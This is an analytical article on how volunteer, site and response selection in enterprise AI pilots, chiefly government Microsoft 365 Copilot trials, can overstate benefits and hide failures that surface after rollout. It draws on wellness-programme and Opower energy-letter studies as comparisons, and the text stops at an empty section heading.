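# Selection Effects in Enterprise AI Pilots and the Failures They Hide

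## What a pilot measures and what a rollout needs to know

An enterprise AI pilot is a time-limited trial of an AI tool with part of an organisation's staff, run to inform a decision about wider use. A rollout gives the tool to all or most of the staff for ordinary work. Several well-documented pilots in British government offices from late 2024 tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It drafts text, summarises documents and meetings, and searches the user's files.

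Pilot participants rarely represent the general workforce, meaning everyone who would have the tool after rollout, including people who did not ask for it. A selection effect is a difference between pilot and rollout results caused by which people, teams, tasks or reports entered the pilot. It can make a tool look better or worse than it is. It can also hide problems, because a tool may run for months among enthusiasts without a mishap and then go wrong when people who never chose it start using it.

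### How an office pilot runs

The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs benefits and state pensions in Britain, ran a trial from October 2024 to March 2025 that illustrates the usual steps. It had 3,549 Copilot licences, which went to staff first come, first served, after they volunteered or a colleague or manager put them forward, according to the department's *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). Only head-office staff took part, which excluded staff in Jobcentres, the local offices where claimants meet officials. The department offered online material and demonstrations, but most of the 19 users it later interviewed could not remember attending a formal session.

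In February 2025 the department surveyed every licence holder, and 1,716 of them (48%) replied. In March it put similar questions to a sample of staff without licences, matched to the users by grade and business area. About 90% of users reported that Copilot saved them time, and the department's statistical estimate of the time saved was 19 minutes a day.

Other pilots vary the steps slightly. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) reports that the Department for Business and Trade required volunteers to agree to take part in the evaluation before they could have a licence. For one week, licence holders kept a diary of each task they did with the tool. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), from the Government Digital Service, covers 20,000 staff in 12 public bodies who used Copilot for three months. In a survey near the end, users estimated that they saved an average of 26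 minutes a day.

The last step is deciding on a rollout, which can be many times larger than the pilot. *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings* (2025), a UK government press release, reported that a trial with more than 30,000 health service workers had found an average saving of 43 minutes per person per day. Eight months later, NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* (2026) announced a rollout to 505,000 clinicians and support staff, about seventeen times as many people as in the trial. The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* put the contract's value at about £120 million. The increase can be even larger, as in Mitchell's *Western Sydney University rolls out Copilot to all staff* (2026), which described an Australian university's expansion from a pilot of 100 users to all staff, including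 casual employees.

Whoever decides on a rollout needs to know what good and harm the tool will do among people who were not in the pilot, but the pilot usually provides participants' accounts of their own experience.

### Two errors that look alike

Two mistakes can occur between that account and the decision. People often call both "bias", but they have different causes and fixes.

One mistake is to credit the tool with what keen users bring to it. Suppose an evaluator compares licence holders with staff who have no licence. The difference between the groups has two parts:

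difference between groups = effect of the tool on licence holders + difference that would have existed without the tool

If the licence holders were already faster or happier in their jobs, the second part is positive and makes the tool look better than it is. If they were slower, the tool looks worse than it is.

The Department for Work and Pensions found signs of both in a single trial of Copilot. Its licence holders had been much more interested in AI beforehand than the comparison group. Before any adjustment, they appeared to save 10 minutes a day. Adjusting for business area, grade, gender, age, type of job and health raised the estimate only to 11 minutes, but also adjusting for interest in AI raised it to 19. The users' advantage in job satisfaction fell from 0.67 to 0.56 points on a seven-point scale after adjustment for interest and experience in AI. Enthusiasm for AI had apparently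 hidden part of the time saving and inflated the gain in satisfaction. The department explains the time result by suggesting that people who enjoy new technology may spend longer on searches or emails anyway, so a raw comparison understates the time Copilot saves them.

That explanation is reasonable, but the adjustment is shaky. The department took no measurements before the trial, and it asked people about their earlier interest in AI when they had already been using Copilot for months. A good experience may have affected how they remembered it. Nearly the whole increase from 11 to 19 minutes depends on that one answer, so neither number is reliable enough to use in a budget.

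The other mistake is to take an effect that is real for participants and assume that it holds for everyone. It survives even if the evaluator has dealt perfectly with keenness. After a rollout, the average effect is a weighted one:

average effect = (share who were like the participants × effect on them) + (share who were not × effect on the rest)

In a hypothetical organisation, a tenth of the staff resemble the pilot group and save 19 minutes a day, while the rest save 5. The average saving is 6.4 minutes. The pilot's figure of 19 minutes is correct for the people it measured, but a manager who multiplies it by the headcount will overstate the benefit about threefold.

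The Work and Pensions estimate doesn't rule this out. Its statistical model has a single number for the effect of holding a licence, so it treats the gain as the same for keen and indifferent staff. The department warned that the users' accounts came from a self-selected group and might not reflect the wider workforce. There is also some reason to expect a gap, because in the cross-government trial the Government Digital Service found smaller savings in the professions and departments that were least familiar with AI tools and least confident with them.

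The NHS press release forecast that a full rollout could save up to 400,000 hours of staff time a month, including 83,333 hours from note-taking in online meetings. The health service holds just over a million such meetings a month, and 83,333 hours is five minutes for each of a million. So the forecast appears to extrapolate the same saving to every meeting, regardless of who attends or whether anyone needs notes. The 43-minute figure may also be based on weak evidence. Office Watch, in *Copilot Saves "43 Minutes a Day"?*, relayed a Private Eye report that a freedom-of-information request had traced the figure to 86 self-reported case studies, which the participating organisations had nominated. If this second-hand account is right, the figure describes the trial's success stories and is a poor guide to its other participants, let alone the 505,000.

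Giving licences at random to half of a pool of volunteers, and comparing them with the other half, separates the tool's effect from the enthusiasm of its users. It does not show whether the results would generalise to other employees, because everyone in the study is still a volunteer. To test that, the pilot has to include people who did not volunteer.

### Four filters, and a limit on exposure

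Evidence from a pilot passes through four filters before it reaches the person who decides.

The people filter is the choice of who gets a licence. When staff volunteer or colleagues nominate them, this creates volunteer bias, because people who put themselves forward differ from those who don't.

The choice of teams and tasks is another filter. An organisation may try the tool where it will do unusually well or badly, which is called site selection bias. The Work and Pensions trial, for example, did not include Jobcentre staff, so it provided no evidence about their kind of work, but their absence does not show whether including them would have improved or worsened the results.

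Survey results depend on who answers and what they report. Of the 20,000 people in the cross-government trial, 7,115 answered the survey. If they differed from those who did not, the results suffer from non-response bias. Participants also cannot report what they did not notice, and they may have reasons to answer favourably. The Department for Work and Pensions acknowledged that its users' wish to keep Copilot might have influenced their answers about time saved.

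Unlike the other three, observation changes how participants behave rather than who is chosen to participate. Staff who know that an evaluation team will read their diaries may check the tool's output more carefully than usual, which is a Hawthorne effect. A change that occurs because the tool is new, and fades with time, is a novelty effect. Neither is strictly a selection effect, but both make a pilot differ from the rollout that follows, and they can mislead in the same way.

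A pilot is separately limited by its exposure, the number of uses in which a failure could have occurred. Even a pilot that chose its participants at random from the entire workforce and got an answer from every one of them could be too small to reveal a fault that occurs once in a hundred thousand uses.

### Overreliance, misuse and edge cases

Three kinds of failure are especially likely to slip past a pilot. The examples that follow are invented.

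Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. For example, an analyst asks the assistant for the notice period in a supplier's contract, and it answers 30 days when the correct figure is 90. The analyst copies the wrong figure into a briefing. Overreliance is measured as the share of wrong outputs that users accept. If the tool gets ten notice periods wrong and staff accept seven of them, overreliance is 70%, no matter how many correct answers they also accepted. In a survey on time savings, the analyst's mistake would count as a few minutes saved.

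In the Work and Pensions interviews, users described reviewing and editing what Copilot gave them. The Department for Business and Trade found that checking of outputs varied by participant and by type of task. If checking is uneven among people who signed up for an evaluation, there is little reason to assume it will be better among people who did not.

Misuse means using the tool for purposes, with data or in ways that the organisation has not approved. For example, a manager whose employer allows the assistant only for drafting and summarising might load a year of team messages into it and ask which members of the team are likely to resign. This is misuse even if the tool works properly and its answer is accurate. Pilot participants generally get guidance on such limits, but their colleagues may not. In a focus group at the Department for Business and Trade, staff from outside the pilot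 knew little about Copilot's capabilities, limitations or security concerns. The group had only six members, so this is weak evidence.

An edge case is an unusual input or situation that the tool or its user handles badly and that a small trial is unlikely to include. For example, an AI assistant might write an organisation's minutes well for months, then record a decision that nobody took when a meeting switches from English to Welsh halfway through.

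These categories can overlap in one incident. If the chair signs those minutes without reading them, the edge case caused the error and overreliance left it uncorrected.

### When a failure counts as hidden

We can learn about pilots from only some of the failures of AI tools at work. A hidden failure must meet three conditions: a pilot's reported results were good, the failure appeared after rollout but not in those results, and a difference between the pilot and the rollout plausibly explains it.

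Suppose the organisation with the Welsh meeting had run its pilot only in its London office, where users were generally satisfied, and the faulty minutes began to appear when the Cardiff office got the tool. That would be a hidden failure, caught by neither users nor managers during the pilot because of the teams and tasks filter. Without a pilot, the same minutes would be an ordinary failure of an untested tool. If participants had complained about mixed-language meetings and managers had gone ahead regardless, the organisation would have ignored a warning, which calls for a different remedy.

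Faults caused by software changes are harder to classify. Suppliers update these products often, and the Department for Work and Pensions cautioned that later versions of Copilot might not perform like the one it tested. A fault introduced by a new version can meet all three conditions, but it is not a selection effect, because a better choice of participants would not have revealed it.

The word "plausibly" leaves room for judgement, because nobody can rerun the rollout after a better pilot. The case is strong when failures cluster among the people, teams or tasks that the pilot left out. When failures are spread evenly across everyone, including former participants, low exposure or the end of close observation is the more likely explanation. Weak pilot evidence alone does not meet the test. Even if the criticism of the NHS figure is entirely right, it shows only that the benefit was overstated,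 not that anything went wrong in use.

Many pilots fail visibly, which is a separate subject from hidden failures. The best-known figure about AI pilots concerns visible failures. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, described the finding as 95% of projects showing no discernible savings or gain in profit. The study behind it, *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), drew on a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviews with representatives of 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. Whatever the right percentage, a company whose pilot shows no return knows it has a problem and can stop or, as many do, try something else. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) examined 51 successful deployments and found that 61% followed at least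 one earlier failure, but because it looked only at successes, it could not determine how many failed projects led nowhere.

Pilots that succeed and mislead are more awkward, because companies fund the rollout on the basis of the good result. In *Getting past the pilot*, Oreskovic (2026) wrote that it is increasingly common for a project to perform well in testing, win approval for a wider rollout, and then stop working properly or miss the expected results. The executives at the discussion he reported mostly blamed planning. One practical cause they named was data, which in a large company is scattered across departments under different access and privacy rules. A pilot team that works with its own well-kept files may never run into those rules. Oreskovic gave no count of such cases, and counting them would require companies to compare each rollout with the pilot that justified it.

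## Who gets a licence

Most pilots have far fewer licences than the organisation has staff, so somebody has to choose who gets them. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies in Microsoft's early study of Copilot could buy at most 300 licences each, enough for only a small fraction of their employees who used Microsoft's office programs. A paid licence is probably wasted on someone who doesn't want to use it, so licences tend to go to people who ask.

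Requests also spread through personal contact. At the Department for Work and Pensions, several interviewed users said they had applied because of their line manager, and one said that two colleagues applied after seeing a demonstration. People who work with an enthusiast are therefore more likely to get a licence than equally suitable staff who do not.

Evaluators have reason to prefer willing participants because they need people who will answer surveys, sit through interviews and keep records of their work. For this reason, the Department for Business and Trade gave licences only to people who agreed to the evaluation. Managers who choose participants tend to pick people they trust, and they may pick themselves.

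In the United States, federal rules give some agencies a further reason to use volunteers. The White House's Office of Management and Budget, or OMB, governs agencies' use of AI through a 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. It requires agencies to follow a set of minimum practices, including testing before deployment and training for operators, for "high-impact" AI. That means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. Pilots are exempt from those practices on four conditions:

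- the pilot is limited in scale and duration;
- the agency's chief AI officer has certified it, and the agency tracks the certification centrally;
- people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out "when possible", with enough notice to decide;
- the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

The memorandum does not require volunteers in every pilot. A trial of an assistant that drafts emails and summarises meetings would normally fall outside the high-impact category, so the opt-in condition would not apply. Where it does apply, it covers anyone who may interact with the system, which can include the public as well as staff. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also required most agencies to list their pilots in the AI inventories due that December.

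The opt-in condition reasonably protects people from a system that the agency has not fully tested. It also excludes from the pilot everyone who would decline, though they may have to work with the system after rollout. An agency that moves from pilot to deployment loses the exemption and must then do the full testing. This is some safeguard for high-impact systems, but ordinary office tools have no equivalent rule.

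### How early adopters differ

Research on how new products and practices spread gives some idea of what these volunteers are like. The standard account is *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) by the sociologist Everett Rogers. He assumed that the dates on which people adopt something new follow a bell curve, and he divided adopters into five categories by how far their dates fall from the average.

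| Category | Time of adoption | Share of adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Innovators | More than two standard deviations before the average | 2.5% |
| Early adopters | Between one and two standard deviations before | 13.5% |
| Early majority | Up to one standard deviation before | 34% |
| Late majority | Up to one standard deviation after | 34% |
| Laggards | More than one standard deviation after | 16% |

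The percentages follow from the shape of the curve, so a company cannot use them to work out how many enthusiasts it employs. Rogers's comparison of early and late adopters is more useful here. Across many studies, earlier adopters tended to have more formal education, higher social status, more contact with people outside their immediate circle, and a greater ability to cope with uncertainty. Age showed no consistent pattern. Early adopters were also the people others asked for advice, which makes them good champions for a new tool but a poor sample of the staff who will eventually use it.

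Rogers's adopters mostly chose for themselves, and a farmer who disliked hybrid seed could keep planting the old kind. In a workplace rollout, the late majority and laggards get the tool in their email program whether they want it or not. A company that wants to predict how a rollout will go needs evidence about these people in particular, and a pilot that relies on volunteers will include few of them.

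The Department for Work and Pensions measured how much its licence holders differed from a comparison group. It used Cramér's V, a statistic that runs from 0, when two groups have the same make-up, to 1, when they differ completely. The figure was 0.48 for initial interest in Copilot, 0.34 for experience with AI, 0.16 for job role, 0.14 for age and 0.11 for grade. The figure for grade is low partly because of how the department matched the comparison group. Even so, an evaluator who checked only the usual personnel records would have thought the two groups much alike.

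### How much a pilot of enthusiasts can mislead

Enthusiasm alone does not distort a pilot's results. Distortion requires that the tool work differently for the people who take part. Let S equal 1 for each member of staff in the pilot and 0 for everyone else, and let the effect be the change that the tool makes for one person, such as minutes saved per day. Then:

average effect among participants − average effect in the workforce = Cov(S, effect) / P(S = 1)

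P(S = 1) is the share of the workforce in the pilot. Cov(S, effect) is the covariance between taking part and the effect. It is positive if participants tend to gain more than other staff would, negative if they tend to gain less, and zero if taking part is unrelated to the gain.

The formula follows from the definition of covariance. The covariance of S and the effect is the average of S × effect, minus the average of S times the average effect across the workforce. Since S is 0 for everyone outside the pilot, the average of S × effect equals P(S = 1) times the average effect among participants, and the average of S is P(S = 1). The covariance is therefore P(S = 1) times the gap in average effect between participants and the workforce, and dividing by P(S = 1) leaves the gap.

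The same gap equals (1 − P(S = 1)) times the difference between participants and non-participants, so even a large trial does little to reduce it if the trial covers a small share of the eventual users. The NHS trial was about 6% of the size of the later rollout. If its participants gained 10 minutes a day more than everyone else would, the trial would overstate the average by 9.4 minutes. A trial of 300 people with the same difference would overstate it by almost exactly 10.

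The evidence on the sign of the covariance is mixed. In the cross-government trial, professions unfamiliar with AI saved less time, which suggests that the covariance is positive and that the pilot overstates the tool's benefit. But *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that an AI assistant helped inexperienced customer-support agents most and did little for the most experienced. A pilot full of skilled staff would understate the benefit of a tool like that.

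The formula also applies to failures. In an invented organisation of 10,000 people, the 15% of staff who are keen let 2% of AI errors through, and the rest let 6% through. The organisation runs a pilot with 500 people, 90% of whom are keen.

errors let through in the pilot = 0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 6% = 2.4%

errors let through in the workforce = 0.15 × 2% + 0.85 × 6% = 5.4%

The pilot covers 5% of the workforce and the covariance is −0.15 percentage points, so the formula gives −0.15 / 0.05 = −3 percentage points, which is the difference between 2.4% and 5.4%. If each person receives 20 wrong outputs a year after rollout, the workforce will receive 200,000. A manager who relied on the pilot would expect 4,800 of them to get through, but the real number would be 10,800. The forecast would be less than half the real number even if every measurement in the pilot were accurate.

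The example assumes that everyone uses the tool equally, which is unlikely. If keen staff use it three times as much as the others, and so encounter three times as many errors, the pilot's rate falls to 2.1% and the workforce's to 4.6%. Both rates are lower because more of the errors reach careful people, but the pilot's is still less than half the workforce's.

Swapping the two groups reverses the result. If keen staff trusted the tool more and let 6% through while the others let through 2%, the rate would be 5.6% in the pilot and 2.6% in the workforce, and the organisation might reject a tool that was safe enough. Volunteer status does not determine which case applies.

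An evaluator who knew which participants were keen could recover the 5.4% by reweighting the two groups to match the workforce. In this example, the 50 participants who were not keen would then make up 85% of the weight, and even they had agreed to join a pilot.

### The Australian trial

The Australian government ran one of the first large public trials of Copilot, from January to June 2024, with about 5,765 licences in 56 agencies. According to *Appendix B*, the methodological annex to the evaluation by the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), participants either nominated themselves or their agencies identified them. The DTA had encouraged agencies to spread licences across grades and job types.

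The spread was nevertheless very uneven, at least among survey respondents. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Methodological limitations* compares the make-up of the respondents with that of the Australian Public Service. The grade rows in the table below combine several of its categories.

| Group | Share of all staff | Share of final survey respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Service delivery | 25.5% | 4.0% |
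| ICT and digital | 5.0% | 22.3% |
| Policy | 7.9% | 14.4% |
| Data and research | 3.7% | 8.3% |
| Senior executives and the two grades below them | 31.7% | 59.5% |
| The four lowest grades | 30.2% | 8.5% |

ICT staff were more than four times as common among respondents as in the public service, and service delivery staff were about six times rarer. The final survey had 831 responses, so about 33 people answered for a quarter of the workforce. (The grade figures for the survey before the trial add up to 110%, so at least one of them must be wrong. The final survey is the safer guide.)

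The table leaves out both service delivery workers who never received a licence and those who received one but ignored the survey, and readers cannot separate the two groups using the published shares. The consequence for readers is the same, but an agency can fix the first problem by handing out licences differently and the second only by getting more people to reply.

In the survey before the trial, 73% of respondents were optimistic about Copilot and 66% were already familiar with generative AI. The Digital Transformation Agency concluded that participants probably felt more positive about Copilot than the public service as a whole.

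It also reported that the sample was large enough to keep the margin of error within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin covers only random sampling error. Participants had nominated themselves, so the real error could be much larger.

If service delivery staff would save 10 minutes a day less than everyone else, their low share of the responses would raise the average saving by about 2 minutes (10 × the difference between 25.5% and 4.0%). An error of that size would not change most decisions. But only about 33 respondents were in a position to report a failure specific to service delivery work, so the trial's figures are more reliable for estimating average opinion than for finding problems.

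### Adjusting for enthusiasm in the Work and Pensions trial

The Department for Work and Pensions tried to correct for volunteer bias statistically. It compared its licence holders with 2,535 colleagues without licences, out of 9,300 it had invited to reply. It then added characteristics to its model one group at a time to see how the estimated effects changed.

| Characteristics in the model | Time saved (minutes) | Job satisfaction (points out of 7) |
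|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.70 |
| Business area, grade, gender, age, job category, health | 11 | 0.67 |
| The same, plus interest in AI | 19 | 0.58 |
| The same, plus experience with AI tools | 19 | 0.56 |

The increase from 11 minutes without interest in AI (95% CI 9 to 14) to 19 minutes with it (95% CI 17 to 22) is unlikely to be due to chance.

The size of the adjustment makes the department's explanation, that people who like new technology spend longer on such tasks anyway, hard to accept. The department's outcome was the average time spent on eight routine tasks, including writing emails, scheduling meetings and checking grammar. It also estimated the saving on each task separately, from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 minutes for searching, and these eight estimates average 19 minutes. The 19 minutes is therefore a saving per task, although the department describes it as a saving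 per day. The eight savings add up to 155 minutes a day, which is implausible when only 30% of users said that Copilot saved them more than an hour.

On the same reading, the adjustment implies that without Copilot the licence holders would have spent 8 minutes longer on each of the eight tasks than similar colleagues who were less interested in AI, or about an hour a day in total. Interest in new technology might lead someone to spend longer on a search, but it is an unlikely reason to spend longer scheduling meetings.

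Workload is a more natural explanation. People who spend more time on email and documents have more reason to want an assistant. The department adjusted for job category, but two people in the same category can have very different workloads. If this is the reason, the department was right to adjust upwards, but the 19 minutes still should not be applied to everyone, because staff who never asked for Copilot may have less of the work that it speeds up.

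The question about initial interest came late, which creates a separate problem. Half of the licence holders recalled being extremely interested in Copilot when they first heard of it, and 77% were extremely interested in keeping it. Their enthusiasm had evidently grown, and this may have affected their memory of how interested they were at first.

The direction of the resulting error can be worked out. Suppose that the department's explanation is right and that each extra point of interest adds k minutes to the time a person spends on these tasks:

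time spent = usual time + k × interest − saving from Copilot (for licence holders)

Now suppose that licence holders remember being r points more interested than they really were. The model will treat them as people who would have spent k × r minutes longer without Copilot, and will credit the tool with the difference:

estimated saving = true saving + k × r

If each point of interest adds 4 minutes and memory inflates interest by half a point, the estimate is 2 minutes too high. The same mistake has the opposite effect on the job satisfaction estimate. Interested staff seem to be more satisfied anyway, so inflated memories lead the model to attribute some of Copilot's effect to interest. By the department's own account, 19 minutes is probably too high and 0.56 for job satisfaction may be too low.

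Experience with AI tools has a similar weakness. The department calls this measure "current" experience in its list of models and "prior" experience in an appendix. If it is current experience, months of using Copilot would raise it, so adjusting for it would remove some of the effect the department wanted to measure. In practice, the adjustment hardly changed either estimate.

It counts in the department's favour that its estimate for work quality, also self-rated, stayed between 0.47 and 0.49 points in every version of the model. If people interested in AI simply gave cheerful answers to every question, adjusting for that interest should have lowered this estimate too.

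The department was inconsistent about the overall direction of the selection effect. It presents the higher figure as more accurate in its results chapter, but warns in its discussion of limitations that self-selection may have led it to overestimate the benefits. The estimate ranges from 10 to 19 minutes, depending on the assumptions. That range does not apply to frontline staff, because a statistical adjustment cannot account for a group that is entirely absent from the data.

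The department gave all its staff the free version of Copilot in April 2025, just after the trial. This version cannot search the department's own data. The trial had tested only the paid version, so the evaluation had collected no evidence on the free one.

### When researchers could check the adjustment

Adjustments like the department's are hard to judge because nobody knows the right answer. *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* provides an unusually clear test because its researchers, Jones, Molitor and Reif, could calculate a programme's effect both ways. They set up a two-year programme at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, starting in 2016. It offered health screening, an online health questionnaire and weekly activities such as fitness classes, with paid time off and cash rewards.

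The researchers invited 12,459 employees to join the study, and 4,834 did so by completing a survey. They then drew lots to offer 3,300 of them a place in the programme. The other 1,534 could not take part. Of those with an offer, 56% completed the screening and questionnaire in the first year.

The people who took up the offer differed from those who declined before the programme began. Their medical spending had been $115 a month lower, against an average of $479, and they were much more likely to have entered a local running event. An employer who looked only at participants afterwards would have seen a healthy group with low medical spending and might well have credited the programme.

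Jones and colleagues deliberately made that comparison between participants and people who had declined the offer, adjusting for many characteristics recorded before the programme. They then used the lottery to compare everyone who had received an offer, including those who declined, with everyone who had not, and scaled up the difference to account for the people who declined.

| First-year outcome | Participants against people who declined, adjusted | Estimate from the lottery |
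|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | $104 lower | $52 higher |
| Entered the local running event | 2.4 points more likely | 1.1 points less likely |
| Campus gym visits per year | 2.2 more | 0.8 more |
| Left the job | 6.3 points less likely | 2.3 points less likely |

None of the lottery estimates in the table differs reliably from zero. For medical spending and the running event, the researchers could rule out the adjusted comparison with 99% confidence. For gym visits, the lottery estimate is too imprecise to rule it out. The programme had no detectable effect on 40 of the 42 outcomes measured in the first year. The exceptions were that more people reported having had a health screening and more believed that management prioritised health and safety.

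Adjustment had helped only a little, as participants' spending was $137 a month lower without it and still $104 lower with it. The researchers had insurance claims, personnel files and a survey from before the programme, far more than the Department for Work and Pensions had for its Copilot users. This is a good reason to doubt that a handful of survey answers can remove volunteer bias from an AI pilot.

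The direction of selection also depended on the outcome. Participants were healthier than people who declined, but less productive on the available measures. They had taken about half a day more sick leave in the previous year and were less likely to work over 50 hours a week. They were also less likely to be in the bottom quarter of the pay scale or to have very high salaries. A pilot's volunteers could similarly be quick with new software and behind with their work, so describing them only as "keen" would be incomplete.

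The study is only partly relevant to AI. It shows that comparing participants with non-participants can show a benefit that doesn't exist, because the comparison credits the tool with what its users bring. It doesn't estimate the covariance term, because a programme with no average effect reveals little about whom it would help most, and the researchers did not rule out benefits for some groups. The lottery also included only employees who had already joined the study. Those who had not joined had higher medical spending, and fewer of them had entered the running event.

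### Random licences among chosen staff

Microsoft's 66-firm experiment uses the same design to study an AI tool. The company recruited large firms that were willing to assign at least 50 of their licences at random, and each firm put forward at least twice as many workers as it had licences to randomise. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 7,137 workers took part, and about half got Copilot. The researchers, most of whom worked for Microsoft, measured behaviour from software logs rather than relying on workers' estimates of the time they saved.

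Workers who were offered Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than those who were not. Their time in meetings did not change significantly.

Dillon and colleagues also estimated the effect on regular users, meaning workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. They estimated that these workers saved 3.6 hours a week, compared with 1.3 hours for the whole group. The method attributes the whole gain to regular users, so 3.6 hours is too high if occasional users saved any time. Firms had put forward all of these workers, yet the average licence holder used Copilot in only 41% of weeks. A pilot that admitted only committed users could report a much larger saving than one that included everyone the firms put forward.

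The 1.3-hour figure also has a selection problem, because each firm chose which workers to enter. Some drew them from a single department. Where firms supplied job details, the participants were mostly analysts, project managers and others in the early or middle part of their careers. The researchers acknowledged that firms may have picked people especially suited to be enthusiastic early users. The covariance between being chosen and benefiting is therefore unknown.

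The firms had selected themselves too. All 66 were large companies that wanted to try Copilot early and were willing to take part in a study of it. Even so, licence holders used it in 6.3% of weeks on average in one firm and 75% in another. A worker's firm explained 25.6% of the variation in use, and the worker's earlier habits with email, meetings and documents explained 11.8%.

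## Which teams and tasks enter the pilot

A company can hand out licences by lottery and still get a misleading result if it holds the lottery only in departments that suit the tool. Suppose it picks three departments with keen managers and well-kept files, then draws lots among all their staff, including people who never asked for a licence. Comparing winners with losers correctly measures the tool's effect in those three departments, but it provides no evidence about the company's other forty, which may gain less or run into more trouble.

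The covariance formula for people also applies to departments of similar size, where S marks the departments in the pilot, and to tasks, where S marks the tasks on which staff try the tool.

Site selection bias is harder to measure than volunteer bias because each site counts as only one observation, so a researcher needs proper tests of the same programme at dozens of sites. The best evidence comes from a programme to save electricity.

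### The Opower trials

The American company Opower posted households two-page letters on behalf of electricity utilities, comparing their energy use with their neighbours' and giving tips on saving. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, collected the results of 111 randomised trials of the letters, which 58 utilities had begun by February 2013. The trials covered 8.6 million households, about one in twelve in the United States.

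In each trial, a lottery determined who received the letters. Households did not apply, and only about 0.6% of recipients cancelled in the first year, so there was almost no volunteer bias among households. Selection could still occur because utilities chose whether to buy the programme and which of their customers to include.

Over the first year, the letters cut electricity use by 1.67% at the first ten sites and by 1.26% at the next 101. A planner who relied on the first ten would have overestimated the savings at the later sites by about a third.

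Allcott then tried to correct the forecast using data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites. One method reweighted those households to resemble the later ones, and the other assumed that the effect varied linearly with each household characteristic.

| Figure for the later 101 sites | Cut in electricity use |
|---|---|
| Actual average | 1.26% |
| Forecast from the first ten sites, reweighted | 1.66% |
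| Forecast from the first ten sites, straight-line model | 1.92% |

The first method barely changed the forecast, and the second made it worse. Homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than others, and they made up 28% of homes at the later sites, compared with 12% at the first ten. The straight-line model therefore predicted that the later sites would do better, but it had no information on whatever made them do worse. In a national programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

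### Why the early sites did better

Part of the decline happened within utilities. Many began with their heaviest users, who had more to cut, and then moved on to other customers. On average, each new site at a utility saved 0.09 percentage points less than the one before it. When Allcott accounted for differences in electricity use, the drop shrank to 0.06 points.

Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to join, and their customers responded more strongly to the letters. For-profit utilities tended to wait until the early trials had succeeded and conservation rules had become stricter. The letters' effect was about half a percentage point smaller among their customers than among those of cooperatives and other non-profit utilities, perhaps because they trusted their utility less.

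Other factors had the opposite effect. Large utilities were more likely to join, since they could spread the fixed costs over more customers, but the letters seem to have worked slightly less well there. Allcott suggests this is because people in cities are less likely to know the neighbours the letter compares them with. The bias from ownership also changed direction over time. By 2013 for-profit utilities made up 74% of Opower's partners and 15% of the utilities that had not joined, so on this count the 111 trials would understate the effect of a national programme. A utility's other conservation schemes could have strengthened the letters' effect or left them less to achieve, but Allcott found no clear relationship.

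Little of the early selection between utilities was deliberate. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 utilities to sign up their first ten, and neither side knew where the letters would work best. Utilities' measured characteristics explained just under a third of the decline in the letters' effect from early to later sites.

Adding more sites did not quickly solve the problem. Allcott compared forecasts from the sites that had joined first with forecasts from the same number of sites drawn at random. The random draws did better, and the gap closed only when all but the last 10 to 30 sites had reported. Adjusting for utilities' characteristics was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites, and the cross-government Copilot trial covered only 12 public bodies. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes a way to choose sites that guards against specific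 threats, but the method works only if researchers can name those threats in advance and have informative data on the candidate sites.

### What carries over to AI at work

A company with few licences will sensibly give them first to people who spend their days on documents, email and meetings. Later licences will go to people who do less of that work, so the average saving will probably fall as the rollout proceeds, even if every figure in the pilot was correct.

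Teams that like the idea of AI, often because their manager does, are like the environmentally minded customers. They are more likely to ask for a place in the pilot and to use the tool once they have it. In Microsoft's experiment, a worker's employer explained more of the variation in use than the worker's earlier habits did. *Adopt-an-AI-Researcher* (2026), a study of possible AI uses at one mid-sized energy company, lists management support and data access among the reasons results might differ elsewhere.

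The parallel with utility ownership is looser. In the 51 deployments Pereira and colleagues examined, resistance came most often from staff functions such as legal, human resources, risk and compliance (35%), ahead of the tool's users inside the company (23%). These departments are likely to join late, as the for-profit utilities did, but nobody has shown that they would also gain less.

Familiarity with one's neighbours has no counterpart, because it matters only for a letter about neighbours.

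Tidy data matters for workplace AI but played no part in Opower's trials. Opower needed little more than meter readings, which every utility has, and its letters were nearly identical everywhere. An assistant that searches a department's files will give worse answers where the files are out of date or contradictory. The same assistant can therefore work better in some departments than in others, so differences between sites may well be larger for workplace AI than they were for Opower.

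Allcott describes a medical case that is closer to this situation. In the 1990s, two large trials of an operation on hardened neck arteries admitted only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the procedure and low death rates. The trials found the operation relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. Wennberg and colleagues later found that death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and that some patients there might have done better with drugs. The trials' results were accurate for the hospitals that took part, but the harm occurred at hospitals that would not have qualified.

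Recent AI studies choose their sites in similar ways, usually for good practical reasons. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) reports a randomised trial at nine summer business camps for school pupils. Participation depended on each camp's capacity to run the tool, willingness to join research, access to technology and ability to collect data. For *Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity* (2026), researchers at a large IT consulting firm set criteria for suitable projects, then worked with project managers to pick the teams. The Department for Work and Pensions left out its Jobcentres. Evaluators cannot use a team that cannot collect data, but that may also be the team where the tool would cause the most trouble.

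### Tasks that developers kept out

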